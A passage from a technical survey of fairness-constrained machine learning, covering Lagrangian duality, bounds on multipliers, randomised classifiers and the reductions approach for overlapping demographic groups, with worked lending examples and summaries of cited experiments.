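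Farina (2025), in *The driver of duality*, identifies separation as the idea behind such proofs: a flat surface can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it. At a boundary point, the surface touches the set and leaves all of it on one side. There are therefore numbers $\mu$ and $\nu_j$, not all zero, such that

$$\mu t + \sum_j \nu_j u_j \ge \mu F^* \quad \text{for every } (u,t) \in \mathcal A.$$

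Neither $\mu$ nor any $\nu_j$ can be negative, because $t$ and each $u_j$ can grow without limit inside $\mathcal A$. If $\mu$ is positive, we can divide by it and set $\lambda_j = \nu_j/\mu$ to get $F(\theta)+\sum_j\lambda_jc_j(\theta) \ge F^*$ for every model. Hence $g(\lambda) \ge F^*$. Weak duality gives $g(\lambda) \le F^*$, so the two are equal.

If $\mu$ were zero, the surface would be vertical and yield no Lagrange multipliers. Slater's condition rules this out. With $\mu = 0$, the inequality becomes $\sum_j\nu_ju_j \ge 0$ everywhere in $\mathcal A$. But the strictly feasible model has only negative violations, and at least one $\nu_j$ is positive, so its sum is negative.

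Minimising $w$ subject to $w^2 \le 0$ is a problem without any slack. Only $w=0$ is allowed, so the optimum is 0. For a multiplier $\lambda > 0$, the minimum of $w+\lambda w^2$ is $-1/(4\lambda)$, which approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows without reaching it. The duality gap is therefore zero, but no finite multiplier solves the dual, and a method that searches for one will keep increasing $\lambda$.

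According to Boyd and Vandenberghe, linear constraints do not need slack, as long as some model satisfies them. Strong duality therefore still holds for a linear model with a convex loss when the covariance between group membership and score must be exactly zero. It may fail when group losses are capped at the lowest achievable level, because that constraint is convex but generally not linear, and no model can satisfy it with slack.

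### How large the multipliers can get

Slater's condition also limits the size of the multipliers. Let $\bar\theta$ be a strictly feasible model and $s$ its smallest slack, so that $c_j(\bar\theta) \le -s$ for every $j$. With optimal multipliers $\lambda^*$ and strong duality,

$$F^* = g(\lambda^*) \le F(\bar\theta) + \sum_j\lambda_j^*c_j(\bar\theta) \le F(\bar\theta) - s\sum_j\lambda_j^*,$$

and rearranging gives

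$$\sum_j\lambda_j^* \le \frac{F(\bar\theta)-F^*}{s}.$$

In the four-cell problem, accepting half of every cell makes both gaps zero, so the smallest slack is 0.1. The bound on the sum of the multipliers is $(0.065-0.0325)/0.1 = 0.325$, and the actual sum is 0.25.

The number of constraints doesn't appear in this bound. Suppose a bank imposes demographic parity with a tolerance $\delta$ around the overall rate, and its loss is the error rate. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has slack $\delta$ in every group, and the better of the two such classifiers has an error of at most 50%. If strong duality holds, the multipliers therefore sum to at most $0.5/\delta$, which is 10 for a tolerance of 5 percentage points. This limit is the same for four groups as for 59,048, though adding groups can change how the total is divided among the constraints. Halving the tolerance doubles the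 limit, and at $\delta=0$ the bound gives no finite limit.

Algorithms rely on such bounds because they usually search for multipliers within a fixed region. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, cap the sum of the multipliers. If the cap is too low, the penalty for violating a constraint may be smaller than the increase in loss from satisfying it. Cotter and colleagues bound the violation when an algorithm stops at an approximate saddle point, where the two players could together still gain up to $\epsilon$. If the cap is $R$ and the algorithm's average multipliers sum to less than $R$, the largest expected violation is at most $\epsilon$ divided by the gap between $R$ and that sum. With multipliers that sum to 0.25, a cap of 0.5 allows a violation of up to $4\epsilon$, while a cap of 0.3 allows up to $20\epsilon$. They also prove a version of the multiplier bound above for this approximate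 case, with the full range of the loss plus $\epsilon$ in the numerator.

Huang and Lin (2023), in *Oracle Complexity of Single-Loop Switching Subgradient Methods*, use a similar bound to prove that their method converges, although the method never computes a multiplier. They merge all the constraints into one by taking their maximum, then bound the multiplier of an auxiliary problem by a constant divided by the slack of a strictly feasible point.

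### How overlapping constraints share the work

The two limits in the example leave the last cell at 0.35, which is 0.15 below the mean of 0.5. Suppose the lender must now also keep that cell within 0.1 of the mean. The new constraint is $\bar r - r_{22} - 0.1 \le 0$, where $\bar r$ is the mean rate, and it gets a multiplier $\lambda_C$. The optimal multipliers solve three equations, one for each limit:

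$$0.4 - 2\lambda_A - \lambda_C = 0.1,$$
$$0.3 - 2\lambda_B - \lambda_C = 0.1,$$
$$0.4 - \lambda_A - \lambda_B - 1.5\lambda_C = 0.1.$$

The left sides are the A gap, the B gap and the last cell's shortfall from the mean. The solution is $\lambda_A = 0.10$, $\lambda_B = 0.05$ and $\lambda_C = 0.10$. The next table breaks down each cell's change by multiplier.

| Cell | Preferred rate | From the A limit | From the B limit | From the cell limit | Final rate |
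|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1, B=1 | 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.6 |
| A=1, B=2 | 0.6 | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| A=2, B=1 | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| A=2, B=2 | 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.15 | 0.4 |

The loss and the dual value are both 0.035. All three constraints push up the rate of the last cell, since that cell belongs to the disadvantaged group on each attribute. Raising this rate narrows both the A gap and the B gap, so giving the cell its own constraint reduces the multipliers on the other two from 0.15 and 0.10 to 0.10 and 0.05.

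The constraints overlap in their effect on the loss. Alone, the A limit would add 0.0225 to the loss, the B limit 0.01 and the cell limit 0.03, a total of 0.0625. Enforcing all three adds only 0.035. The cell limit, which applies to the intersection, adds the most by itself but only 0.0025 once the other two are in place. The A and B limits together add 0.0325, the sum of their separate increases. This is because the four cells are equal in size, so narrowing one gap with the smallest possible increase in loss leaves the other gap unchanged.

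Overlap can also increase the multipliers. If one constraint required lowering the overall rate for A=2 while another required raising the rate of a cell inside it, each would partly offset the other, and both multipliers would be larger than if either constraint were imposed alone.

### Multipliers as marginal prices

A multiplier also measures how much the optimal loss would fall if its limit were slightly looser. With only the A and B limits, and a tolerance of $\delta_A$ on the A gap, the optimal loss is

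$$\left(\frac{0.4-\delta_A}{2}\right)^2 + 0.01.$$

Its derivative at $\delta_A = 0.1$ is $-0.15$, which is minus the A multiplier. Loosening the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the loss by 0.001475, close to the $0.15 \times 0.01 = 0.0015$ predicted from the multiplier. A constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, since loosening it makes no difference. Because of this property, called complementary slackness, only the binding constraints can have positive multipliers, even in a problem with thousands of groups.

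For larger changes, the predicted loss can be too low but never too high, so the multiplier never overstates how much a stricter limit raises the loss. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive from weak duality that the optimal loss after loosening a limit by $u$ is at least $F^* - \lambda^* u$, with negative $u$ for tightening. For example, this formula gives a loss of at least 0.0475 after cutting the A tolerance from 0.1 to 0, and the true figure is 0.05.

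The multiplier on one limit depends on which other limits are in force. The A limit's multiplier is 0.15 without the cell limit and 0.10 with it. A regulator estimating what parity between two groups costs a lender would therefore get different answers from the same data, depending on which intersectional groups the lender already has to protect.

When constraints are redundant, the optimal multipliers may not be unique. Suppose the lender replaces the A limit with two limits, so that the acceptance rate for A=1 may be at most 0.05 above the mean and the rate for A=2 at most 0.05 below it. The two groups are equal in size, so both distances are half the A gap and the two limits always hold or fail together. Any non-negative multipliers that sum to 0.30 are optimal, such as 0.30 and 0, or 0.15 and 0.15. The acceptance rates and the loss are the same in every case.

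The rate at which the optimal loss changes then depends on whether the limit is loosened or tightened. Loosening only the first of these limits leaves the optimal loss unchanged, because the second still binds. Tightening only the first by a small amount raises the optimal loss by 0.30 per unit. The optimal loss therefore has a kink at this point, and the multiplier can take any value from 0 to 0.30.

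Overlapping groups routinely produce such redundancy, because a large group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of its cells. If every cell in a group is exactly at its limit relative to the overall rate, and the group has the same tolerance, then the group is at its limit too. Its multiplier can then trade off against those of the cells, so one run's multipliers are not a sound basis for ranking groups by how much protecting them worsens the objective.

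### A gap between two classifiers

Rates in the example could take any value, but a real classifier either accepts a given person or doesn't. Take the smallest possible family, with just two classifiers and one constraint:

| Classifier | Error | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| $h_2$ | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Only $h_2$ satisfies the constraint, so the best feasible error is 0.3. The dual function is the lower of two lines:

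$$g(\lambda) = \min(0.1+0.2\lambda,\; 0.3-0.2\lambda).$$

The lines cross at $\lambda = 0.5$, where both equal 0.2. This is the dual value, so the duality gap is 0.1. Slater's condition holds because $h_2$ has slack, but the problem isn't convex, since the hypothesis class contains nothing between the two classifiers.

There is also no saddle point. At any multiplier below 0.5, $h_1$ minimises the Lagrangian and violates the constraint, so the multiplier should rise. Above 0.5, $h_2$ minimises it and has slack, so the multiplier should fall. At exactly 0.5 the two tie, but 0.5 is not the best multiplier for either one. A method that alternates between updating the classifier and the multiplier can therefore switch between $h_1$ and $h_2$ forever. Cotter and colleagues warn of this behaviour when the standard Lagrangian method is applied to a non-convex problem.

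### Closing the gap by randomising

Now suppose the lender chooses a classifier at random for each applicant, using $h_1$ with probability $q$ and $h_2$ otherwise. The expected error is $0.3-0.2q$ and the expected violation is $-0.2+0.4q$. The constraint holds for any $q$ up to 0.5. At $q=0.5$ the error is 0.2, which equals the dual value, so there is no duality gap.

The same method works for any family of classifiers. A randomised classifier's error and group rates are averages over the classifiers $h$, weighted by their probabilities $Q(h)$. The objective and the constraints are therefore linear in $Q$, even if each $h$ is a neural network and the error is the 0–1 loss. Randomising leaves the dual value unchanged, because an average of Lagrangian values can never be lower than the smallest of them, so the best response to given multipliers can always be a single classifier. The primal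 optimum falls to the dual value. Agarwal and colleagues use this linearity, together with their cap on the multipliers, to prove that the min-max and max-min problems have the same value and that a saddle point exists.

Cotter and colleagues prove that, with $m$ constraints, an optimal mixture needs at most $m+1$ classifiers. If only $k$ of the constraints bind, it needs at most $k+1$. The example has one constraint and needs two classifiers. With thousands of groups, $m+1$ is large, but $k$ may still be small.

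Randomising makes the problem convex, but it can still be hard to solve. For given multipliers, training still requires finding the single classifier with the lowest Lagrangian, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find it for flexible models with a 0–1 loss. The theory of Agarwal, Cotter and their respective colleagues assumes a training procedure that can do so, at least approximately.

A single classifier sometimes does as well as a mixture. If a lender accepts applicants by a score that varies continuously, a small change in the threshold changes the error and the rates only slightly, and a deterministic rule may have nearly the same rates as the mixture. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) finds that randomised classifiers can systematically beat deterministic ones when this continuity fails, for example when many people share the same estimated probability of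 repaying. The lender then has to accept all of them, reject all of them or draw lots. A related continuity condition is used in a result relevant to neural networks. In *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning*, Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2023) prove strong duality for non-convex losses over sufficiently rich classes of functions, if Slater's condition holds and no single description has positive probability.

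### Is it fair to decide by chance?

Under the even mixture, anyone whom $h_1$ accepts and $h_2$ rejects has a 50% chance of being accepted. Two applicants with identical records can get different answers, and one applicant who applies twice may be rejected and then accepted. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) lists this among the ways randomised classifiers violate intuitive notions of fairness. It also notes that someone who can keep trying will eventually get a wrong decision. For example, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on each case is likely to err within a few hundred attempts.

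One reply is that people with equal odds have been treated equally, however the coin lands. The usual definition of individual fairness, as stated in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), supports this because it requires that similar individuals have similar probabilities of each outcome, not that they receive the same outcome.

But a mixture can fail even this weaker test. Suppose $h_1$ accepts incomes above $40,000 and $h_2$ accepts incomes above $50,000. Under a 50/50 mixture, someone who earns $39,999 has no chance of acceptance and someone who earns $40,001 has a 50% chance. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) object to such jumps, which can give similar members of the same protected group very different chances. A deterministic threshold is no better, since a single cut-off at $45,000 makes the chance jump from 0 to 100%. The mixture replaces that jump with two smaller ones. The remaining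 objection is that a mixture can treat identical applicants differently, which a deterministic rule never does.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) goes further and argues that fairness often requires randomness. When there are too few jobs or life-saving medicines for everyone who deserves one, and it is unclear who deserves them most, a lottery gives weight to every claim. This is a good argument for lotteries among people with similar claims, but it only partly supports the mixtures described here. Their probabilities come from balancing error against violations of the group constraints and have no particular connection to the strength of anyone's claim. The argument also has little force where nothing is scarce, as when a court decides whether a defendant may await trial at home.

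Randomisation also weakens the guarantee for small groups. The mixture meets its limits on average over the random draws, but if each person has a 50% chance of acceptance, the actual acceptance rate typically differs from the expected rate by about 16 percentage points in a group of ten, compared with half a point in a group of 10,000. A randomised classifier therefore gives the least reliable protection to people in small intersections, whom the extra constraints are supposed to protect.

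A lender can stop repeat applications from changing the result by storing each person's first draw. Drawing one classifier for everybody would also treat identical applicants alike, but it gives up the fairness guarantee, because in the example half of all draws would select $h_1$, which exceeds the limit by 0.2. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) proposes that, when a deterministic rule is required, the lender pick a single classifier that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. In the example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ tie, so the lender must either break the limit with $h_1$ or accept an error of 0.3 with $h_2$.

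## The reductions approach: fair training as repeated weighted classification

Most organisations that train classifiers already have software that works well when accuracy is the only goal. Agarwal and colleagues reuse that software to solve the constrained problem. Their method, a reduction, trains a series of ordinary classifiers on the same data, reweighting the training examples each time, and returns a random mixture of the results. The base learner can fit linear models, decision trees or neural networks, as long as it accepts example weights, and it needs no code for fairness constraints.

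This works because the Lagrangian is a sum over people. The error rate and every group's rate are averages over individual predictions, so once the multipliers are fixed, we can calculate in advance how much each person's prediction adds to the total.

### Turning multipliers into costs

In cost-sensitive classification, person $i$ comes with a cost $C_i^0$ for predicting 0 and a cost $C_i^1$ for predicting 1, and the learner looks for the classifier with the lowest total cost. For demographic parity around the overall rate, the costs are

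$$C_i^0 = \mathbf 1\{y_i \neq 0\}, \qquad C_i^1 = \mathbf 1\{y_i \neq 1\} + \sum_{g\,\ni\, i}\frac{\lambda_g}{p_g} - \sum_{g}\lambda_g.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the prediction would be wrong and 0 otherwise. Each group has two limits, and $\lambda_g$ is the multiplier on the upper limit minus the multiplier on the lower one. A positive $\lambda_g$ therefore raises the penalty for approvals in the group, and a negative one lowers it.

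The first sum runs over the groups that person $i$ belongs to. We divide by $p_g$, the group's share of the data, because one approval changes the rate of a small group more than that of a large one. The last sum is the same for everyone and appears because each approval also raises the overall rate, with which every group is compared. Agarwal and colleagues write out this example for disjoint groups, where the first sum has a single term, but their general cost formula gives the version above when groups overlap.

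Ordinary weighted training can handle these costs. Each person's training label becomes the prediction with the lower cost, and their weight is the difference between the two costs.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants are women, 20% of each sex are black, and the approval rates of women and of black people are both too low. Let $\lambda_g$ be −0.1 for each of these two groups and zero for men and white people.

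| | Change in the cost of approval | Weight if the person repaid | Weight if the person defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Black men | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| White women | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| White men | +0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

For a black woman, the cost of approval changes by $-0.1/0.5 - 0.1/0.2 + 0.2 = -0.5$, which includes a term from each of her groups. Wrongly rejecting her now costs three times as much as wrongly approving her. Suppose the bank then adds black women as a third group, also with $\lambda_g = -0.1$. The group is 10% of the population, so this takes another 1.0 off the cost of approving her and adds 0.1 to everyone's, bringing her total change to −1.4. Approving a black woman who defaulted then costs −0.4, less than the zero cost of rejecting her, so her training label flips from "reject" to "approve".

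Caps on group error lead to a simpler formula. Diana and colleagues derive the weight on person $i$'s loss for overlapping groups $G_k$:

$$w_i = \frac1n + \sum_{k:\, i\in G_k}\frac{\lambda_k}{|G_k|}.$$

With multipliers of 0.1 on women, black people and black women in the same population, an error on a black woman counts $1+0.2+0.5+1 = 2.7$ times as much as one on a white man. An error on a black man counts 1.5 times as much, and one on a white woman 1.2 times.

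These weights are never negative, so a convex loss stays convex, but equality constraints can produce negative weights. A negative weight is harmless under the 0–1 loss, where it is equivalent to a positive weight on the other label, but it makes the squared error of a linear regression non-convex. Diana and colleagues could compare the two approaches on a bicycle-rental regression only because the weights there happened to stay positive. For classification with negative weights, they used an existing workaround that fits one regression to the cost of each label and predicts the label with the lower estimated cost.

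### The algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues find the saddle point by having the two players of the Lagrangian game move repeatedly. Let $v_k(h)$ be the violation of constraint $k$ by classifier $h$ on the training data, and let $m$ be the number of constraints. Every constraint has a running score $\theta_k$, which starts at zero. Each round $t$ has five steps:

1. Set the multipliers to $\lambda_{t,k} = B\,e^{\theta_k}\big/\big(1+\sum_{j} e^{\theta_j}\big)$.
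2. Compute everyone's costs and call the learner once to get $h_t$, the classifier with the lowest Lagrangian.
3. Average over the rounds so far. The mixture $\hat Q$ gives each past classifier equal probability, and $\hat\lambda$ is the mean of the past multipliers.
4. Stop if neither player could improve the Lagrangian by more than a chosen accuracy $\nu$ by moving away from $(\hat Q, \hat\lambda)$ alone.
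5. Otherwise add $\eta\,v_k(h_t)$ to each $\theta_k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The multipliers always sum to less than $B$ because the 1 in the denominator accounts for the rest. This lets all the multipliers shrink when no constraint is violated. In the first round, they all equal $B/(m+1)$, so the terms for each group's upper and lower limits cancel in the costs. The first classifier is therefore the one ordinary training would produce.

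The method is called exponentiated gradient because the scores are exponents, so each update scales the multipliers instead of adding to them. With $\eta = 2$, if one constraint is violated by 0.1 in every round and another has slack of 0.1, the ratio of the first constraint's multiplier to the second's grows by a factor of $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ per round, or about 55 over ten rounds.

The stopping test in step 4 requires each player's best reply to the averages. If $\hat Q$ satisfies every constraint, the best multipliers against it are all zero. Otherwise, the multiplier on the most violated constraint is $B$ and the rest are zero. Finding the best classifier against $\hat\lambda$ requires a second call to the learner.

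The two-classifier example from the discussion of duality shows why averaging matters. The best reply switches from $h_1$, which violates the constraint, to $h_2$, which satisfies it with slack, once the multiplier passes 0.5. With $B=2$ and $\eta=1$, the multiplier starts at 1, and the learner returns $h_2$ six times while the multiplier falls to 0.46. The two classifiers then alternate. Neither is a good answer alone, but after 100 rounds the mixture contains $h_1$ 47 times and $h_2$ 53 times. Its error is 0.206, close to the optimum of 0.2, and it meets the constraint with slack of 0.012.

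When the algorithm stops, the mixture's training error is at most $2\nu$ above that of the best feasible mixture, and the mixture violates no constraint by more than $(1+2\nu)/B$. Two further theorems extend these guarantees from the training data to the population.

### Why the number of rounds grows slowly

Let $\rho$ be the largest absolute value that any $v_k(h)$ can take. Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues states that, with a suitable learning rate, the algorithm stops after at most

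$$\frac{4\rho^2B^2\log(m+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds. The proof starts from a known bound on regret, which is how much more the multiplier player could have gained with the best fixed multipliers in hindsight. For exponentiated gradient, every fixed $\lambda$ whose entries sum to at most $B$ satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\lambda^\top v(h_t) \le \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\lambda_t^\top v(h_t) + \epsilon_T, \qquad \epsilon_T = \frac{B\log(m+1)}{\eta T}+\eta\rho^2B.$$

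The logarithm appears because the worst constraint starts with a share of $1/(m+1)$ of the total weight, and a share that grows exponentially takes time proportional to $\log(m+1)$ to become large.

Suppose the multiplier player switches from $\hat\lambda$ to some other $\lambda$. Adding the classifiers' errors to both sides of the regret bound gives the first inequality below:

$$L(\hat Q,\lambda) \le \frac1T\sum_t L(h_t,\lambda_t)+\epsilon_T \le \frac1T\sum_t L(\hat Q,\lambda_t)+\epsilon_T = L(\hat Q,\hat\lambda)+\epsilon_T.$$

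The second holds because $h_t$ was the best reply to $\lambda_t$, so no mixture does better against it. The equality holds because $L$ is linear in the multipliers. If instead the learner switches from $\hat Q$ to some other $Q$, the same facts give

$$L(Q,\hat\lambda) = \frac1T\sum_t L(Q,\lambda_t) \ge \frac1T\sum_t L(h_t,\lambda_t) \ge \frac1T\sum_t L(h_t,\hat\lambda)-\epsilon_T = L(\hat Q,\hat\lambda)-\epsilon_T.$$

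So neither player can gain more than $\epsilon_T$. Setting $\eta = \nu/(2\rho^2B)$ makes the second term of $\epsilon_T$ equal to $\nu/2$, and the first term falls to $\nu/2$ once $T$ reaches the number in the theorem.

Going from 8 constraints to 8,000 multiplies the bound by $\log 8{,}001/\log 9 \approx 4.1$. With the 236,192 inequalities for equalized odds over ten binary attributes, the bound is only 5.6 times as large as with 8 constraints.

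The logarithm depends on the multiplicative update. Diana and colleagues use an additive update for their version with error caps. With $m$ caps, they bound the number of rounds needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ by $(1/\epsilon^2+2m)^2/(4\epsilon^2)$. At $\epsilon=0.05$, going from 8 caps to 8,000 multiplies that bound by about 1,550.

The cap $B$ affects the number of rounds far more than the number of constraints does. Halving the guaranteed violation $(1+2\nu)/B$ requires doubling $B$, which quadruples the number of rounds, about the same increase as going from 8 constraints to 8,000. With $\rho=1$, $\nu=0.01$ and 8 constraints, guaranteeing violations of at most 0.02 takes $B=51$ and up to 229 million rounds.

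In practice the algorithm stops when the measured gap is small enough, which can happen much sooner. After 100 rounds of the two-classifier example, neither player could gain more than 0.0062, whereas the bound for that run is 0.094.

### What each round costs

The theorem covers only the number of rounds, not the work within each one. Step 5 requires the violation of every constraint, so going from 8 constraints to 8,000 multiplies the work in this step by 1,000. With four times as many rounds, the total work of checking constraints could grow about 4,000-fold.

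The learner's part of each round does not grow this way, because it receives one label and one weight per person however many groups there are. Computing that weight takes longer, though, because with ten binary attributes each person belongs to 1,023 groups. A program can save time by counting approvals in the 1,024 full intersections and adding these counts to get the larger groups' rates, but it still has to compute a number for every constraint.

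### Grid search over the multipliers

A lender that needs a deterministic classifier can skip the game, train one classifier for each point on a grid of multipliers, and keep the one with the best balance of error and constraint violation. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this when there are very few constraints. *FIFA* (2022), which combines both versions of the reduction with a method for imbalanced data, suggests the same.

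With two disjoint groups and demographic parity, the grid has one dimension, because the changes to the two groups' approval costs, weighted by group size, always sum to zero, so one determines the other. With four groups, demographic parity takes three dimensions and equalized odds six. At 20 values per dimension, the two-group grid requires 20 training runs, while the four-group grids require 8,000 for demographic parity and 64 million for equalized odds. The grid also grows quickly when groups overlap. Ten binary attributes need ten dimensions if each is constrained only separately, and 1,023 if all their intersections are constrained.

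A finer grid also cannot remove a duality gap, since the best solution may be a mixture.

### Experiments with the reduction

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on four datasets: Adult (48,842 people), the COMPAS records used to predict reoffending (7,918), a study of who passes the US bar exam (20,649), and a Dutch census used to predict who has a prestigious job (60,420). The protected attribute was sex in Adult and the Dutch census, and race (limited to black and white people) in the other two. A second version of Adult combined sex with race (white or non-white) to give four groups. They trained the base learners, logistic regression and boosted decision trees, on 75% of the data and tested them on the rest.

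The comparison used three fairness baselines. Post-processing, from Hardt and colleagues, adjusts a trained classifier's scores separately for each group. Reweighting and relabelling, both from Kamiran and Calders, change the data before training and were used only for demographic parity. Relabelling works only with two groups, so the four-cell test excluded it.

On the test data, the reduction matched or dominated every baseline, up to statistical uncertainty. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both error and fairness violation and better on one of them. Relabelling was often dominated by another method. Reweighting was not, but it frequently left substantial disparities. Post-processing reduced disparities to zero within noise, but sometimes with higher error than the reduction had at the same disparity. Grid search closely matched the full algorithm on the test data,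 although it sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where the relative increase in error was largest.

None of these tests uses overlapping groups. The four groups in the Adult dataset are disjoint, and the experiment sets no separate limits for women or for non-white people.

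A later and much larger comparison, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, was less favourable to the reduction. It trained 1,000 models on each of five US Census datasets under equalized odds, with four race groups. The reduction was among the two best methods that build fairness into training, but taking the most accurate model and choosing a separate threshold for each group matched or beat all of these methods. The reduction also took about ten times as long to fit as its base learner. The paper argues that earlier comparisons disadvantaged post-processing because they gave methods base models of different quality and compared exact parity with relaxed parity.

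This is strong evidence for disjoint groups in tabular data, if the lender is allowed to use race when deciding. It is weaker evidence for overlapping groups, where a person in several groups has no single group threshold.

Diana and colleagues ran the equal-error version of the reduction on COMPAS with groups defined by race and by sex at once. Every group had a training error of 0.38 to 0.39. When they instead minimised the worst group's error with the same base learner, no group's error exceeded 0.325, so requiring equal errors made the predictions worse for every group. Part of the difference may come from the base learner, which only approximates the best response under the 0–1 loss.

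### A plug-in classifier for overlapping groups

Training a new classifier in every round is unnecessary if we already have good estimates of each person's probability of repaying. Call this probability $\eta(x)$, and let $s(x)$ be the change in the cost of approval from the multipliers. The expected cost of approval is $1-\eta(x)+s(x)$ and that of rejection is $\eta(x)$, so the best reply is to approve whenever

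$$\eta(x) > \frac{1+s(x)}{2}.$$

Yang and colleagues use this idea in their plug-in algorithm, GroupFair, which estimates the probabilities once and then recomputes only the thresholds as the multipliers change. In the earlier example with two constrained groups, the thresholds are 0.25 for black women, 0.35 for black men, 0.5 for white women and 0.6 for white men. They differ by intersection even though the constraints concern only sex and race separately. More generally, Yang and colleagues prove that under a continuity condition, the best fair classifier has a separate rule for each full intersection, whichever overlapping groups the constraints protect. Each rule is at most a mixture of two weighted classifiers. GroupFair needs everyone's attributes at decision time.

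GroupFair can also call a weighted learner in each round, as the reduction does. The table compares average training times in seconds.

| Dataset and groups | Weighted learner | Plug-in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, single attributes | 684.4 | 11.5 | 60 |
| Adult, single attributes | 424.0 | 8.5 | 50 |
| German credit, single attributes | 187.0 | 4.4 | 43 |
| Law school, single attributes | 68.6 | 3.8 | 18 |
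| Adult, all combinations | 817.0 | 699.8 | 1.2 |
| German credit, all combinations | 40.4 | 13.0 | 3.1 |
| Law school, all combinations | 49.4 | 17.7 | 2.8 |

The tests with all combinations multiply each gap by the group's size, so times are comparable within a row but not between the two halves of the table. Even so, the plug-in's advantage almost disappears on Adult. Adult has seven binary attributes here, which define up to 2,187 combinations. Evaluating all their constraints probably takes most of the time, so a faster learner makes little difference.

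For single-attribute groups, where Yang and colleagues tested a penalty on differences in average predictions, both versions reached much better combinations of error and violation than the penalty did. The plug-in seemed to violate the limits more often on test data. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated probabilities are responsible, and these errors have a larger effect in their bound when groups are small. The datasets were also small, with 1,000 to 2,020 examples each.

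### Several criteria and many classes

The reduction can impose demographic parity and equalized odds together by stacking their constraints, and it can handle more than two labels. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) gives every label its own set of constraints, so nobody has to decide which outcome counts as favourable. For one binary attribute, imposing both criteria requires 24 inequalities with two labels, 48 with three and 120 with five.

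In each round, every person gets a vector of weights with one entry per label. The algorithm uses the label with the largest positive entry as the training label and the largest absolute entry as the training weight. With three or more labels, this loses information, because all the other labels count as equally wrong even if their entries differ. The convergence theorem allows for a learner whose responses are within $\tau$ of the best. After $T$ rounds, the gap is of order $B\sqrt{\log(m+1)/T}+\tau$, and more rounds do not reduce the second term.

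Boubekraoui and colleagues compared three versions of the method with plain logistic regression on seven datasets with three or more labels. They checked three fairness measures per dataset, and at least one version dominated plain logistic regression in 19 of the 21 cases. Predictive performance fell mainly on the two datasets with the most labels. The version for equalized odds was undominated in 18 cases, the version for both criteria in 12, and the version for demographic parity in 11.

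On three binary datasets, the joint version reduced disparity on every measure, while training for demographic parity alone worsened the measures related to equalized odds on Adult. But the joint version's gaps were generally slightly larger than those of a version trained for one criterion, as expected when the criteria conflict. With random forests as the base learner, resampling the training data did best, but with boosted trees the reduction did.

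The experiments show that the method handles many constraints from several criteria, but they do not test constraints from many overlapping groups because each dataset had one protected attribute. Boubekraoui and colleagues leave intersections to future work.

### When each call trains a large network

Repeated training is practical for small models. Boubekraoui and colleagues report that it takes 6 to 10 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2 seconds for plain logistic regression. For a network that takes a day to train, 20 rounds would take 20 days, or 40 if every round also runs the stopping test. The lender would also have to store up to 20 networks, although each prediction uses only one.

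Tuning further multiplies the amount of training, since each tolerance and each criterion needs a new run. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the reduction served as a baseline on 12 prediction tasks, with boosted trees as the learner. The comparison required retraining 33 × 12 × 3 = 1,188 model configurations, while a single pretrained network covered every task and constraint.

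The reduction also lowered the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, from 0.803 to about 0.69–0.70. The drop was about the same at every tolerance, so the constraints may not be the main cause. A mixture of a few yes-or-no classifiers produces few distinct scores, which makes it poor at ranking people even when its error rate is low.

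Large networks also weaken the guarantee, because Theorem 1 assumes a best reply in every round and neural-network training is not guaranteed to find one. Starting from the previous round's network or taking only a few gradient steps per round would save time, but the theorem would not apply because neither shortcut ensures a best reply.

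## When there are too many groups to list

The reduction stores a multiplier for every constraint and updates all of them in every round. For the census dataset with 56,008,799 possible groups, demographic parity would need about 112 million multipliers. A training method can avoid this in three main ways. It can search for the group with the worst violation and penalise only that group, compute each multiplier from a description of the group, or start with no fairness constraints and add one whenever a group turns out to exceed its limit.

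Each method first needs a rule for which groups count. The rule cannot include every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Courts have faced a similar question, as in *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, where five black women sued over a seniority system that disadvantaged black women. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) reports that the court did not let them sue specifically on behalf of black women, and that the judge was concerned about the proliferation of protected classes.

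Kearns and colleagues consider only groups defined by a simple rule on the protected attributes. The rule can be a conjunction, such as "woman and over 60", or a linear threshold, which gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose weighted total reaches a cutoff.

### Weighting violations by group size

For demographic parity, Kearns and colleagues require every group $g$ to satisfy

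$$P(g)\,\big|P(h(X)=1)-P(h(X)=1\mid g)\big| \le \gamma,$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the population and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. If $\gamma = 0.01$, the rate of a group with half the population may differ from the overall rate by 2 percentage points, and that of a group with a tenth of the population by 10 points. A group with less than 1% of the population has no protection at all. The version for false positive rates compares people with the true label 0, and its weight is the share of the whole population that has this label and belongs to the group.

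The left side is the absolute covariance between group membership and the prediction. It cannot exceed 0.25, so values that look small can be serious. A violation of 0.025 could mean a 25-point gap for a tenth of the population.

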